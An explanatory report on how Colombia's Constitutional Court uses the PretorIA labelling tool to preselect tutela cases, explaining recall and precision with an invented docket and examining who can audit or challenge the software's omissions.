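# Who checks the AI tools that rank or select cases for courts?

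## What do case-selection tools do, and what would it mean to check one?

Many courts receive more cases than their judges can read. Colombia's Constitutional Court, an extreme example, received about 5,000 rulings a day in early 2026, up from about 2,400 in 2019, according to figures from its president, Paola Meneses, in Universidad del Rosario's *La IA solo debe apoyar las decisiones judiciales no sustituirlas* (2026). To help choose which cases judges look at, some justice systems now use selection tools, which are software that labels, ranks, filters or groups cases and so affects which ones a judge sees, or sees first. The best-documented is PretorIA, built to help the Colombian court's staff label and search incoming rulings.

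### The tutela

These rulings come from the tutela, a claim that anyone in Colombia can bring before any judge, under Article 86 of the Constitution, for the immediate protection of a fundamental right. A patient whose insurer refuses a treatment might file one. Claimants can use it only if they have no other remedy in court, or provisionally, to prevent irreparable harm. The judge has ten days to decide and must put the claim ahead of everything except habeas corpus. The losing side can appeal once. Whatever the outcome, the file then goes to the Constitutional Court, which can choose whether to review it. Saavedra and Upegui (2021) report in *PretorIA and automating the processing of human rights cases* that the Court received 620,242 such files in 2019 and issued 404 decisions on tutelas. In preselection, staff or judges pick from all these files the rulings that the selecting judges will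 consider.

In Spanish the word *tutela* also means guardianship, as of a child, and some English texts on the subject mistranslate it that way. The Spanish abstract of a paper by Aponte Pinzón, *Responsabilidad civil sobre la inteligencia artificial*, mentions "revisar acciones de tutela", which the English abstract translates as the review of "guardianship actions". The law firm CMS gives the same translation in *The Constitutional Court of Colombia pronounces on the use of generative artificial intelligence* (2024). An English sentence about software "selecting guardianships" therefore refers to selecting tutelas, not to custody or minors. "Writ of protection", used in GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights, is a much closer translation.

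### Four functions, one docket

To see what selection software changes, suppose that ten rulings reach a constitutional court on the same morning and the judge has time to read five. The court's criteria favour urgent cases, new legal questions and rulings that contradict its precedents. If she could read all ten, she would find that four meet the criteria.

| Case | Matter | Meets the criteria? |
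|---|---|---|
| 1 | Insurer postpones a routine appointment | No |
| 2 | Insurer refuses a cancer drug for a child | Yes, urgent |
| 3 | Pension office answers a letter late | No |
| 4 | University withholds a transcript | No |
| 5 | Village objects to a new kind of water licence | Yes, new question |
| 6 | City hall ignores a request for documents | No |
| 7 | Employer dismisses a pregnant worker, and the lower court ignores precedent | Yes, contradicts precedent |
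| 8 | Insurer delays a refund for travel to hospital | No |
| 9 | Prison refuses a prisoner transport to dialysis | Yes, urgent |
| 10 | Neighbours quarrel over noise | No |

The judge who wrote the ruling in case 9 treated it as a dispute about prison vans, and the word "health" does not appear in the ruling.

**Labelling** attaches categories to each ruling, such as "health", "pensions" or "child claimant". All ten rulings stay in the pile. But if one of the four health cases lacks the health label, a judge who searches for that label gets only cases 1, 2 and 8, and has no reason to suspect that a fourth exists.

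**Ranking** puts the ten cases in order. Suppose the order is 2, 7, 1, 5, 8, 3, 9, 6, 10, 4, and the judge starts at the top but has time for only five. She doesn't reach case 9, which is seventh, though she would have on a quieter day.

**Filtering** uses a cut-off. If the software passes on only the first five cases in the same order, the judge reads the same files she would have read from the ranked list. But if she has an hour to spare, she has no more files to read, because the other five never reached her. She could ask for case 9 only if she already knew about it.

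**Grouping** puts similar cases together, and the related task of scheduling gives them dates, as the English tool for listing hearings does. Grouping software might bundle cases 1, 2 and 8 as complaints about insurers. The judge opens case 1, finds a postponed appointment, and treats the whole bundle as routine. The bundle also contains the case about a child's cancer drug, which was at the top of the ranking but now gets no more attention than a late refund. A poor schedule does similar damage through delay, as when the prisoner in case 9 gets his hearing two months too late for it to help him.

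The judge decides every case she takes up, whichever of the four functions the software performs. Erick Rincón, dean of law at Universidad del Rosario, says PretorIA selects cases by the judge's criteria but does not replace the judge's decision. "Selects" may or may not be the right verb for PretorIA, but the two claims are consistent, because a judge can be entirely free in deciding the cases before her and still have had no say in which cases those were.

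What a high rank means depends on what the software sorts by. In *Designing AI for Prosecutorial Governance*, Sobrino, Hernández and colleagues (2026) describe a system they developed with the state prosecutor's office in Zacatecas, Mexico, for use by prosecutors and their staff rather than judges. Each week, the model estimates the chance that each open file in the intake unit will leave the unit within six months. Staff receive a list of 300 files from the top of the ranking and decide what to do with them. A file can leave because another unit takes it over or because no further action is feasible, so a high rank means that the file will probably leave the unit soon, not that the complaint is serious. The model also produces a second list of roughly 1,000 files that are least likely to leave, because many of these have been idle for a long time or may have passed the legal time limit.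 This second list is useful because staff would otherwise be likely to overlook files at the bottom of the ranking.

### Missed cases, recall and precision

A missed case is one that met the court's criteria for attention but that nobody brought forward. When the list contains five cases from the invented docket, case 9 is the missed case.

Recall and precision measure how well the list did. Recall is the share of the deserving cases that the tool found, here three of four, or 75 per cent. Precision is the share of the cases on the list that deserved to be there, here three of five, or 60 per cent. Both depend on how many files the judge reads. If she reads only the first three, precision rises to 67 per cent, but recall drops to 50 per cent because case 5 is missing too. If she reads seven, recall reaches 100 per cent and precision falls to 57 per cent. If she reads all ten, recall is still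 100 per cent, but precision is 40 per cent and the tool has saved her no reading.

Arithmetic alone can't determine the right stopping point, because that depends on how many wasted readings a court will accept to avoid one missed case. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on software that predicts reoffending, likewise argues that choosing the score at which such software declares a person high-risk is a normative decision, because it trades one kind of error for the other.

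Accuracy, the proportion of cases that the tool sorted correctly, is a poor substitute for either measure. It is 70 per cent in the invented docket, but when deserving cases are rare, even a tool that finds none of them can score far higher. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the example of a group in which fewer than 5 per cent reoffend. A model that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95 per cent of the time for that group. The imbalance is far greater for tutelas. If the rulings worth reviewing were about as scarce as the 404 decisions of 2019 among 620,242 files, a tool that selected nothing would have an accuracy above 99.9 per cent and a recall of zero. (Some of those decisions covered several files, which hardly alters the result.) A claim that a selection tool is "96 per cent accurate" is therefore close to meaningless unless we know what was counted.

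Precision alone can also mislead. In tests on historical data, the best Zacatecas model had a mean precision of 0.74 for its list of 300, so about 222 of the listed files closed within six months. Sobrino and colleagues rightly measure recall too, because precision doesn't measure how many closable files were left off. A short list also limits recall. If 900 files were about to close, even a perfect list of 300 would contain only a third of them.

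The Zacatecas team could compute these figures because the office's database records whether a file closed, both for files on the list and for those off it. Software that scores a person's risk of reoffending has a similar advantage, but it is a separate class of tool, although the two often appear in the same discussions of AI in court. In the United States, COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again or to miss a court date. Colombia also had such a tool, PRISMA. Prosecutors were to consult it before asking for pretrial detention, but the prosecutor general's office suspended it over the risk of bias, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Colombia* (2026). Saavedra and Upegui stress that PretorIA, by contrast, works on the texts of rulings and does not score people.

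Pretrial risk scores can be checked against later events. A released defendant either is or isn't arrested again, and although nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done, researchers have enough outcomes to work with. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial instruments that scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a common measure of how well they sort defendants by risk, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. They chose to study risk scoring partly because it has such benchmarks, which questions of legal correctness lack. With a case-selection tool, no later event shows whether a case deserved a judge's attention. Someone who knows the court's criteria has to read the file and decide, and two such readers may disagree. Findings about risk scores therefore only partly apply to selection tools.

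The person affected is also in a different position. A defendant with a high risk score still comes before a judge, usually with a lawyer who can dispute the score. The prisoner in case 9 has no chance to argue because, as a result of the tool, the judge does not take up his case.

### Appeal, human review and audit

People who say that a court's software is "subject to checks" may have any of three quite different things in mind.

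In an appeal, a higher court reviews whether one decision was right. The dismissed worker in case 7 could appeal against the first judge's ruling because that ruling existed, gave reasons and concerned her. Appeals are good at correcting single errors for people who know they have been affected by one. They reveal almost nothing about how a tool performs across a whole docket, because higher courts see only the cases that somebody chose to appeal.

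Human review means that a person looks at the output before it takes effect. Its value depends on what that person looks at. Suppose a clerk reviews the list of five and strikes out cases 1 and 8. Precision rises from 60 to 100 per cent, but recall stays at 75 per cent because case 9 was not on the list she reviewed. She will find case 9 if she reads all ten files carefully, but the court then has the same workload that led it to buy or build the software.

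An audit examines whether the tool works across many cases. The auditor takes a sample that includes files the tool passed over, has qualified people read them without knowing what the tool did with them, and compares their conclusions with the tool's results. An audit is internal if the court that uses the tool carries it out, and external if the auditor is a body that has access to the records and neither built nor uses the tool. Neither kind reopens anyone's case. If an audit finds that recall is 75 per cent, meaning the tool picked out three-quarters of the cases it should have, that is a reason to repair the tool, but a prisoner whose file was missed needs some other route to get it back before a judge.

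Auditing the software alone is also not enough. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three questions that people often confuse: how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than a human would, and how its advice affects human decisions. A tool that does well on one may do poorly on another. For example, a selection tool with excellent recall does little for claimants if judges ignore its list, and a mediocre tool may still select cases better than tired clerks do.

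All three checks are hardest to apply to a missed case, because a lawyer can attack the written reasons in a wrong judgment, but a decision to pass over a case often leaves only an entry on a list. In Colombia, Article 33 of Decree 2591 of 1991 has two judges of the Constitutional Court choose tutelas for review "with no express grounds and at their sole discretion". Saavedra and Upegui explain that claimants have no right to selection and cannot appeal a refusal. Certain officials may ask the Court to reconsider, a request known as an insistence. Otherwise, the file goes back to the court where it started, to be archived. The prisoner has the ruling against him but no document explaining why the higher court did not review it, and he cannot find out whether a judge read his file or a search failed to return it.

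Users also notice low precision much sooner than low recall. A judge who opens case 1 sees within minutes that it is routine and puts it aside, so low precision annoys users and they complain. Low recall doesn't prompt complaints inside the court, because users don't see the cases the tool leaves out. They could work with a tool for years and find its lists sensible while it missed a quarter of the cases they would have wanted to see.

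Courts overlooked deserving cases before they had software, so a fair audit would compare a tool's errors with those clerks make rather than expect the tool to be perfect. But software repeats the same error. A clerk who overlooks case 9 may well catch the next prisoner's claim, while a rule that depends on the word "health" will miss every ruling worded like case 9 until somebody reads the files it didn't select.

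## How does Colombia's Constitutional Court choose tutelas, and what does PretorIA do?

When a tutela file reaches the Constitutional Court, the Secretary General gives it a new number and decides when its batch will come up for selection. Saavedra and Upegui, writing for the Colombian research centre Dejusticia, describe the next steps under the internal rules the Court adopted in 2015.

### From the lower court to the selecting judges

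Law students working as interns (*judicantes*) in the judges' offices do much of the early work. They prepare a "schematic summary" of a ruling, which gives the file number, the parties, the first court, the facts, what each court did and the legal issues, and ends with the intern's own observations and conclusions. An analysis unit supervises the interns, sets common standards for the summaries, compiles statistics and warns the judges of possible corruption. It has nine members, one from each judge's office, and a coordinator chosen by the Court's presidency.

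A file can reach the selecting judges by three routes. The analysis unit, or one of the selecting judges acting alone, can preselect it using the file's summary. A member of the public can petition the Court to consider it within a set period. After a refusal, an authorised official can submit an insistence. The Court sends every other file back for archiving.

The petition could help someone like the prisoner in case 9 of the invented docket, whose claim about dialysis looked like a dispute over prison vans. It would put his file before the selecting judges regardless of how an intern or a program had assessed the ruling. But he would have to know about the procedure and file the petition in time.

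Each month the Court draws two judges by lot, in rotation, to form the selection chamber. They choose cases from the files that have reached them, and the Court publishes their choices in a selection order. It then randomly assigns the chosen cases to three-judge review chambers at a public hearing. The full Court instead decides some cases because they are especially important for case law or because it has joined several files.

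### The criteria

The Court's 1992 rules had one article on selection, and the 2015 rules have five. Saavedra and Upegui trace the change to the "Pretelt scandal", in which Judge Jorge Pretelt was accused of taking bribes to influence which tutelas the Court selected. The new rules list three groups of criteria for the selecting judges to consider.

| Group | What the judges look for |
|---|---|
| Objective | Case law that needs unifying; a new subject; a need to rule on a particular line of case law; a right whose content or scope is unclear; a possible breach of the Court's precedent |
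| Subjective | Urgent need to protect a fundamental right; need for a "differential approach", which takes account of a claimant's membership of a specially protected group |
| Supplementary | The fight against corruption; rulings by international bodies; tutelas against court decisions; the general interest and serious harm to public assets |

In the invented docket, the cases about the water licence and the dismissed worker meet objective criteria, and those about the child's cancer drug and the prisoner's dialysis meet a subjective one. The judges can also select a case for reasons outside the listed criteria.

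The selection order must mention the criteria the judges used, but it does so very briefly. For example, an August 2020 order includes a case that Colpensiones, the state pension administrator, brought against a section of the Council of State, Colombia's highest administrative court. The entry lists an objective criterion (disregard of precedent) and a supplementary one (a tutela against a court decision), with no further explanation.

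The wording of these criteria may have changed. A letter from the Court's secretariat, the Corte Constitucional's *Oficio STA-021-2026* (2026), cites internal rules adopted in 2025, which appear to have replaced the 2015 rules.

### How many files, and how few reviews

In 2019 the Court received 620,242 files, or about 12,000 a week. A pair of judges selects cases each month, which works out at nearly 52,000 files per pair. Two people can't read that many rulings in a month, so most claimants' chances depend on preselection, which interns and the analysis unit largely carry out.

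The process produced 404 decisions that year, an average of 34 a month. Review chambers issued 364 of them and the full Court issued 40. The total is only a proxy for the number of files selected.

In 2022, the Court received 633,463 tutelas and selected 407, or about one in 1,556, according to *Implementación de la Inteligencia Artificial en las Altas Cortes de Colombia* (Sierra Cadena, 2024), which takes the count from the Court's management report for that year. Grenfieth Sierra Cadena is a law professor at Universidad del Rosario who helped to develop PretorIA.

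The tutelas the Court selects differ in subject mix from those it receives. In 2022, health accounted for 24.7 per cent of the tutelas received and 17.7 per cent of those selected, while due process, the right to fair procedure, accounted for 16.7 per cent of those received and 33.7 per cent of those selected. On those figures, a tutela about due process was nearly three times as likely to be selected as one about health. This need not be a fault, because the criteria favour new questions and breaches of precedent, and many patients may have the same complaint about the same delay. An auditor therefore couldn't judge the selection by checking whether its mix of subjects matches that of the incoming files.

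If the figure of 5,000 files a day for early 2026 refers to working days, it amounts to roughly 1.3 million files a year, about twice the 2022 total. Universidad del Rosario's figure of 2,400 a day for 2019 is evidently per working day, because it takes about 258 such days to reach that year's total. But the same article's figure of 160 a day for the Court's early years comes from dividing 57,800 files by 365. Per working day, it would be about 224, so the daily volume would have grown roughly 22-fold since then rather than 31-fold, still far more than an office can absorb by reading faster.

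### The Prometea trial

The Court's interest in software began at a conference at Universidad del Rosario in Bogotá in September 2018. One speaker was Juan Corvalán, a public prosecutor in Buenos Aires and director of IALAB, the artificial intelligence laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires. In meetings around the event, Colombian officials told him about the Court's workload, which was visible in pictures of tutela files stacked high in its corridors. He thought Prometea, a system his office already used, might help.

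Prosecutors in Buenos Aires must give the city's highest court a legal opinion on certain cases. Prometea finds the relevant documents, compares the new case with earlier ones, looks up how prosecutors resolved those and proposes the same solution. It can also draft the opinion, which a prosecutor who agrees only has to sign. A 2020 Inter-American Development Bank study, cited by Universidad del Rosario, found large time savings. Work on a procurement file, for instance, fell from 90 minutes to one. These time savings don't show whether the opinions were right.

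The Court, the university and the Buenos Aires prosecutors signed an agreement in November 2018 to try Prometea on tutelas about health. The trial ended in January 2019. According to IALAB's website, Prometea read 2,016 rulings and suggested 32 as priority cases in under two minutes, a task that would have taken a person 96 working days.

The comparison implies that a person reviews 21 rulings a day and that the system put forward 1.6 per cent of those it processed. At that rate, the 620,242 files of 2019 would have given the selecting judges about 9,800 suggestions, in a year when the Court issued 404 tutela decisions. The trial covered only health, so the true number could be quite different, but people would still have had to make most of the choice.

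IALAB's figures include neither precision nor recall, so they don't show whether the system chose well. Measuring those would require someone to read the 32 rulings and at least a good sample of the other 1,984. The Court's own account of the trial, which Saavedra and Upegui quote, is much more modest. It lists lessons about poor data, the difficulty of getting software to read ordinary language, rights over the code and the danger that some variables would introduce bias.

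Universidad del Rosario's publicity invited people to see the first artificial intelligence system for justice at the Constitutional Court, although the Court had only finished an exploratory test. Saavedra and Upegui date the presentation to 5 February 2019, while Sierra Cadena writes that the team presented the first "Pretoria" pilot on 25 January, using a name that the Court adopted only later.

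### From Prometea to PretorIA

After the trial, the full Court wanted to look at other options before committing. It also had no budget of its own for the work. An alliance led by Universidad del Rosario, with contributors such as the bank Bancolombia and the oil company Ecopetrol, offered support and invited proposals from five teams, including groups from MIT and New York University. IALAB won, partly because it already knew the Court. Saavedra and Upegui report that the companies had no say in the design and that the Court did not manage the money.

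Development began in October 2019, again with the right to health. Staff from the judges' offices worked with IALAB to decide which facts and legal issues the software should look for. They kept little of Prometea, dropping the chat interface and the predictive function, which had been the main attraction in Buenos Aires. The Court named the new system PretorIA after the praetor, a Roman magistrate, and the last two letters stand for *inteligencia artificial*.

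The full Court approved the next phase on 1 July 2020 and presented PretorIA to the public on 27 July. It then hired its own team of two computer scientists and two statisticians. Between July and October, IALAB took them through the system in 15 sessions. By December the team was still deciding which labels were good enough to use, and the Court did not expect to start using the system before 2021. The Blavatnik School of Government gives 2020 as the year the Court implemented it, which probably refers to the approval or the public launch.

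### How a ruling gets its labels

As it stood in December 2020, PretorIA had six modules.

1. The **integrator** fetches the ruling. Lower courts send rulings through two electronic systems or, since July 2020 only in exceptional cases, on paper.
2. The **extractor** takes the text out of the document. A paper ruling first needs scanning and character recognition.
3. The **loader** registers the document, its text and the settings for the next step.
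4. The **classifier** attaches the labels, and is the heart of the system.
5. The **database** stores the results.
6. The **gateway** connects the other five, so that the Court can add or replace a module without rebuilding the rest.

The staff see the results on a web page, where they can search rulings by label or word, look at statistics, or open a "summary" of a ruling. The summary only lists the labels that apply to the ruling and doesn't describe what happened in the case.

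People on the Court's side wrote the rules that the classifier follows. A member of the team explained the principle to Saavedra and Upegui: if one pattern appears in the text, and another also appears or is absent, the ruling falls under a given criterion. The patterns are regular expressions, a standard notation that lets a single entry match many forms of a word or phrase. The real rules work on Spanish legal prose and are more elaborate than the following invented one, which attaches the label "treatment refused" if a sentence in the ruling meets three conditions:

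- (a) it contains *drug*, *surgery*, *treatment* or *dialysis*;
- (b) it contains *refused*, *denied* or *rejected*;
- (c) neither *never* nor *not* comes directly before the word in (b).

| Sentence in the ruling | (a) | (b) | (c) | Label | Right result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The insurer refused the drug that the child's doctor had prescribed. (Case 2) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Attached | Yes |
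| The insurer never refused the surgery. | Yes | Yes | No | None | Yes |
| The insurer moved the appointment to March. (Case 1) | No | No | – | None | Yes |
| The prison had no van free on the days of his dialysis. (Case 9) | Yes | No | – | None | No |

The rule matches dialysis as a treatment but detects no refusal, because the judge in case 9 described the refusal as a shortage of vans. If somebody adds *had no* to condition (b), case 9 gets its label, but so does a ruling that says "The patient had no complaints about the treatment." The team can write an exception for complaints, then find another sentence that needs one. If the next judge writes that transport "was unavailable", the rule will miss that prisoner's case too.

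A good rule can also fail because of an error in an earlier module. If character recognition misreads *dialysis* as *dia1ysis* on a badly scanned page, condition (a) fails. A court that wants to know why its software missed a ruling therefore has to check the extracted text as well as the rule.

Some of the Court's criteria suit this method better than others. Rulings mention a claimant's age or pregnancy in fairly predictable words, so a label can help a judge find someone who may need special protection. New legal questions are much harder to detect, because nobody can write a pattern for an issue they haven't thought of. The village in case 5 objects to a new kind of water licence, and a program could label the ruling "water" without showing that the Court had never ruled on the point. Breaches of precedent are also hard to detect, because a lower court that ignores a precedent may well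 not mention it, and the evidence is then outside the text that the classifier reads.

### Why this was neither machine learning nor prediction

In 2020, PretorIA labelled texts using rules that people had programmed, which set out which patterns led to which label. The topics of the 15 handover sessions are consistent with this, since several covered building regular expressions and classification rules. In supervised machine learning, by contrast, people give a program many correctly labelled examples, and the program derives the link between text and label from them. It might learn that "van" and "dialysis" together often go with refused treatment, without anyone having programmed that link.

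Because the rules are written out, a reader who finds that case 9 lacks its label can go through the conditions and see that (b) failed. With a learned model, the reason may lie in thousands of numerical weights that no one can read as a rule. But Saavedra and Upegui say that hand-written rules take deep knowledge of the field and a great deal of time to write and test, and the Court's team expected to keep comparing its labels with human ones for as long as it used the technique.

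Prometea proposes how a case should end by looking at how similar cases ended. PretorIA makes no such prediction. Its label "treatment refused" describes what the ruling contains and doesn't estimate whether the claimant should win or whether the selecting judges will want the case.

Sierra Cadena writes that the team set out to use machine learning, along with statistics, classification and word searches, on tutelas about health. He is describing what the team intended, while the Court's staff were describing the hand-written rules in the tool they received, so the two accounts don't conflict. His account is still a good reason not to assume that the method has stayed the same since 2020.

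### Conflicting accounts

Published descriptions of the software disagree on whether it selects cases, and some of the disagreement comes from mixing up two systems.

| Date | Account | What it claims |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | IALAB on the Prometea trial | The system read 2,016 rulings and suggested 32 priority cases |
| August 2020 | IALAB infographic on PretorIA | PretorIA uses supervised machine learning and can predict |
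| Seen in late 2020 | IALAB web page on its work for the Court | PretorIA suggested 32 priority cases out of 2,016 rulings |
| March 2021 | Saavedra and Upegui | PretorIA labels rulings by hand-written rules and "does not suggest cases" |
| March 2026 | Blavatnik School of Government | PretorIA is a "trained search engine"; Prometea flags urgent tutelas |
| July 2026 | Universidad del Rosario | PretorIA makes the selection by the judge's criteria, without replacing the judge's decision |

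The claim on IALAB's web page uses figures from the Prometea trial, and the video on the page shows the presentation of that trial, months before work on PretorIA began. Saavedra and Upegui conclude that someone probably changed the name from Prometea to PretorIA in an old text. They had interviewed the Court's Secretary General and technical team, who were taking over the code at the time, so their account of the system in 2020 deserves more trust than the developer's publicity.

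It is unclear whether PretorIA selects cases for the Court in 2026. A statement that year by the law dean Erick Rincón, taken literally, describes a program that picks the cases, but he adds that it only supports an administrative procedure. He may mean that the software finds the rulings that match a judge's search, which would agree with the 2021 account. His university managed the development project, so he is well placed to know, but one sentence in a university magazine is weak evidence that the tool has acquired a new function.

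"Administrative" is also a doubtful description of the work PretorIA supports. The Court held in 1995 that selecting tutelas is part of its judicial work and can never count as an administrative act. If so, a tool that helps choose the cases is involved in the exercise of judicial power, even if the labelling it does looks clerical. This affects which outside bodies may examine the tool.

### What the Court uses in 2026

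The most specific recent description comes from the Blavatnik School of Government, which reports that PretorIA processed about 4,500 cases a day as of March 2026. The Court used it alongside the traditional procedure, in which staff still review each case individually and select by hand. The figure suggests that PretorIA now handles more than the health cases it began with. Health made up about a quarter of the tutelas received in 2022, so a tool limited to health could hardly process 4,500 cases a day when about 5,000 arrive in total. Both daily figures are rounded and come from different sources, so the difference doesn't show that PretorIA skips 500 cases.

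The word "trained" in "trained search engine" is weak evidence of how PretorIA works. In early 2020 the Court's president told the newspaper *El Tiempo* that the Court had to "train the machine and teach it to think", while the project was moving towards hand-written rules. It is unclear whether PretorIA still uses such rules or now uses machine learning for some or all of its labels.

The same description also places Prometea in the Constitutional Court, where it flags urgent tutelas that the judges may accept or reject. It credits Prometea with cutting the time needed to select urgent cases from 96 days to two minutes. IALAB published those figures after the 2018–19 trial, so this passage very probably describes that trial rather than a second system in daily use.

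That passage also gives an accuracy rate of 96 per cent for "identifying relevant cases". The figure is for Prometea, and the passage does not say which cases were tested or who decided that they were relevant. Journalists and officials who quote it for PretorIA are therefore quoting another program's figure. Saavedra and Upegui report that in late 2020 the Court's team was measuring how often PretorIA's labels were right, but they give no result. No accuracy figure for PretorIA is established, and neither is its recall, which would matter more to the prisoner in case 9.

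The harm from a missing label depends on what staff do with the files a search doesn't return. If an intern reads every ruling anyway, PretorIA can save time on the obvious cases and the intern may still notice case 9. If staff start with a search and stop once they have enough good candidates, they may never read case 9. The Blavatnik School of Government describes the first arrangement. But at the 21 rulings a day implied by IALAB's estimate, reading 5,000 new files every working day would take about 240 people working full-time. Far fewer could manage if "reviewed individually" meant a glance at each file, but at a glance case 9 looks like a dispute about prison vans, so they could still miss the issue the label should have flagged.

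## Who can check PretorIA now?

The claim that no independent process reviews PretorIA's output is partly right. Several officials, some of them outside the Court, can put an overlooked tutela back before the selecting judges. But they deal with one case at a time and look at the ruling rather than the labels or searches that may have led staff to overlook the case. There is no sign that anyone outside the Court has audited the software.

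### Checks inside the Court

The Court's technical team is best placed to find errors because it has the code, the rulings and the labels. A team member told Saavedra and Upegui in 2020 that the team compares PretorIA's labels with ones that people attach by hand, starting with about 2,500 rulings. When the labels differ, the team can rewrite a rule or drop a label.

This tests whether the labels are right, but a claimant also needs someone to read the case. In the invented docket, case 5 could have a correct "water" label and still go unread because nobody searched for that label.

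The analysis unit has broader duties. Under the 2015 rules, it must look for problems in the selection procedure and propose solutions to the full Court. It must also report tutelas in which lower courts ignored the Court's precedents. If its members noticed that the procedure was missing prisoners' dialysis claims, they would have to report it. But the unit can only make proposals, and it supervises the interns who do much of the preselection, so it would be reviewing its own work.

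*El problema del procesamiento de información en la selección de tutelas* (Jaramillo Sierra and Barreto Rozo, 2010) reports that the Court had a poor record of checking itself. Until about 2003, three lawyers read the assistants' summaries and advised the selecting judges. The Court then dropped this second reading and reduced the required summary to the file number, the parties and the right at issue. Thirty-three assistants did the work, mostly law students and recent graduates, none of them full-time. The Court had no data on which kinds of case its judges tended to select, and it had not evaluated its methods. It also sent the files back to the lower courts, where researchers had almost no chance of recovering them.

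The 2015 rules address some of this by requiring statistics and regular reports. PretorIA could help with the lost files because its database stores the labels. An auditor could check those labels later if the Court also kept the text of each ruling, but it is unclear how long the Court keeps the labels or the texts.

### Petitions from the public

Each month the selection chamber publishes an order on the Court's website listing the files it will consider and the deadline for public petitions, according to the Colombian judiciary's guide *ABCDE de la Acción de Tutela*. The chamber selects a case only if both judges vote for it, according to a guide on the website of the legal newspaper Ámbito Jurídico.

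Petitioners write before the judges choose, so they can't know whether staff have already preselected their file or which labels it has. They are working around the tool without checking it. The Court held in 1995 that people who send these petitions are not exercising the constitutional right of petition, because selecting cases is judicial work, although its Secretary General does reply to them. A claimant whose lawyer watches the Court's website can use this route far more easily than the prisoner in case 9.

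### Insistence

After a selection chamber refuses a case, four kinds of official have 15 calendar days to insist that it be reconsidered: any judge of the Court, the ombudsman, the state's legal defence agency and the Procurador General, who heads the body that disciplines public servants (the Procuraduría). A different selection chamber, also drawn by lot, considers the request the following month. If nobody insists in time, the exclusion is final.

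The Defensoría del Pueblo's *Resolución 669 de 2000* (2000), which governs how the ombudsman's office handles requests, allows him to insist when a review might clarify the scope of a right or prevent serious harm. The prisoner in case 9 has a good argument on the second ground, but he would have to act quickly, and the Court announces exclusions by posting a notice, without having to notify him personally. According to Jaramillo Sierra and Barreto Rozo, the ombudsman's office asked for the Court's file number and copies of the claim and rulings. It turned away requests that arrived in the last five working days, which left claimants about a week. A committee of the office's lawyers then decided whether to insist.

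Their figures for the ombudsman cover nine years:

| Year | Requests received | Insistences submitted | Cases selected | Success rate of insistences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 1,658 | 262 | 74 | 28% |
| 2001 | 1,378 | 160 | 77 | 48% |
| 2002 | 1,278 | 105 | 44 | 42% |
| 2003 | 1,429 | 104 | 55 | 53% |
| 2004 | 1,660 | 182 | 90 | 49% |
| 2005 | 2,136 | 189 | 50 | 26% |
| 2006 | 2,374 | 162 | 40 | 25% |
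| 2007 | 2,423 | 152 | 50 | 33% |
| 2008 | 2,172 | 273 | 84 | 31% |

Over the whole period, the office received 16,508 requests and submitted 1,589 insistences. The Court selected 564 of these cases for review, which is more than a third of the insistences but only about one in 29 of the requests.

Jaramillo Sierra and Barreto Rozo found that all authorised officials together submitted insistences on 2,072 files between 2002 and 2006, and that the Court selected 789 of these files, or 38 per cent. (Their yearly figures add up to slightly different totals, 793 out of 2,049.) Judges of the Court that had refused the cases used this check most, submitting roughly 600 of the 984 insistences in 2005 and 2006.

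Estimates of the ordinary selection rate in those years ranged from 0.67 to 2.2 per cent, so an insistence greatly improved a case's chances. Officials insisted on the cases they thought strongest, and the second pair of judges may have had different preferences from the first, so the 38 per cent figure does not measure how often the first pair was wrong. Still, more than a decade before PretorIA, a closer reading turned up hundreds of cases that one pair had passed over and another wanted to review.

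Insistence reaches very few claimants. In 2007, Colombian courts received 361,641 tutelas, while the ombudsman's office received 2,423 requests, about seven for every thousand tutelas. The number of insistences in recent years is not established. If there were still about 500 a year, they would have covered fewer than one in a thousand of the files that reached the Court in 2019.

The Court's record-keeping has improved somewhat. In 2010 it had no reliable archive of insistences, its selection orders did not name the official who had insisted, and some judges considered their own insistences private communications. By August 2020 the orders had a column for the insisting authority, which in the Colpensiones case lists the state's legal defence agency. A table on the website of Ámbito Jurídico, apparently from one judge's office, also gives the ground and outcome of each insistence. One entry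 records a request that the Court take a case because it had already selected two closely related ones, and notes that the Court took the case in October 2013.

Even a complete register of insistences wouldn't show whether PretorIA had played any part in a refusal. A successful insistence would bring back one prisoner's case, but the faulty rule would stay in place for the next prisoner unless somebody told the technical team.

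### Hearings, information requests and the promised code

The Rama Judicial says that any citizen can attend the public selection hearing and that delegates from the Procuraduría and the ombudsman's office take part. The Court also posts the hearings on YouTube, where Saavedra and Upegui say it gives much more information than the law requires. Viewers can see the Court assign the selected cases at random, which makes it harder to steer a case towards a friendly judge. But nobody mentions case 9, so viewers learn nothing about it.

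Information requests could reveal more about the software. Law 1712 of 2014, on access to public information, applies to courts, and Saavedra and Upegui argue that it covers how PretorIA works in general. The Court could refuse by citing the confidentiality of the judges' deliberations or the effective administration of justice, but it would have to justify the exception. The requester could then ask the Court to reconsider, or file a tutela. The ruling on that tutela, like all tutela rulings, would go to the Constitutional Court, where PretorIA would presumably label it.

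In 2020 the Court called PretorIA open source and promised to publish its code, manuals and tutorials later. It said it was waiting because the developer had not delivered the code and the tool was not yet in regular use. Neither reason appears to apply any longer. The developer took the Court's team through the source code later that year, and by 2026 PretorIA was processing thousands of rulings a day. It is not clear whether the Court has kept its promise. An article from Universidad del Rosario in July 2026 called for strict transparency and supervision because decisions were being made in a "dark box". The phrase suggests that the code was not public, but it is too vague to confirm it.

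The code would be most useful to outsiders if PretorIA still relies on hand-written rules. A patients' association could run its members' rulings through the code, discover that rulings like case 9 get no label, and identify the condition that failed. The association still wouldn't know which searches the staff ran or which rulings they read.

### Audit and disciplinary bodies

There is no sign that Colombia's comptroller general or its disciplinary authorities have examined PretorIA. The comptroller audits public spending, and developing PretorIA involved little of it. Under the agreement between the Court, the university and the developer, neither the Court nor the Superior Council of the Judiciary, which administers the courts, paid for the development. The private sponsors also donated a server worth US$22,481. The staff who now run the system are paid with public money, but an auditor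 could approve their pay without checking whether the software missed case 9.

Disciplinary bodies look for misconduct, and an intern who trusts a search that misses a ruling has probably broken no rule. The Constitution leaves accusations against the Court's judges to Congress. Data protection law adds little oversight. Saavedra and Upegui saw no new threat to personal data, because the Court already received the files and the parties' names are irrelevant to the labels.

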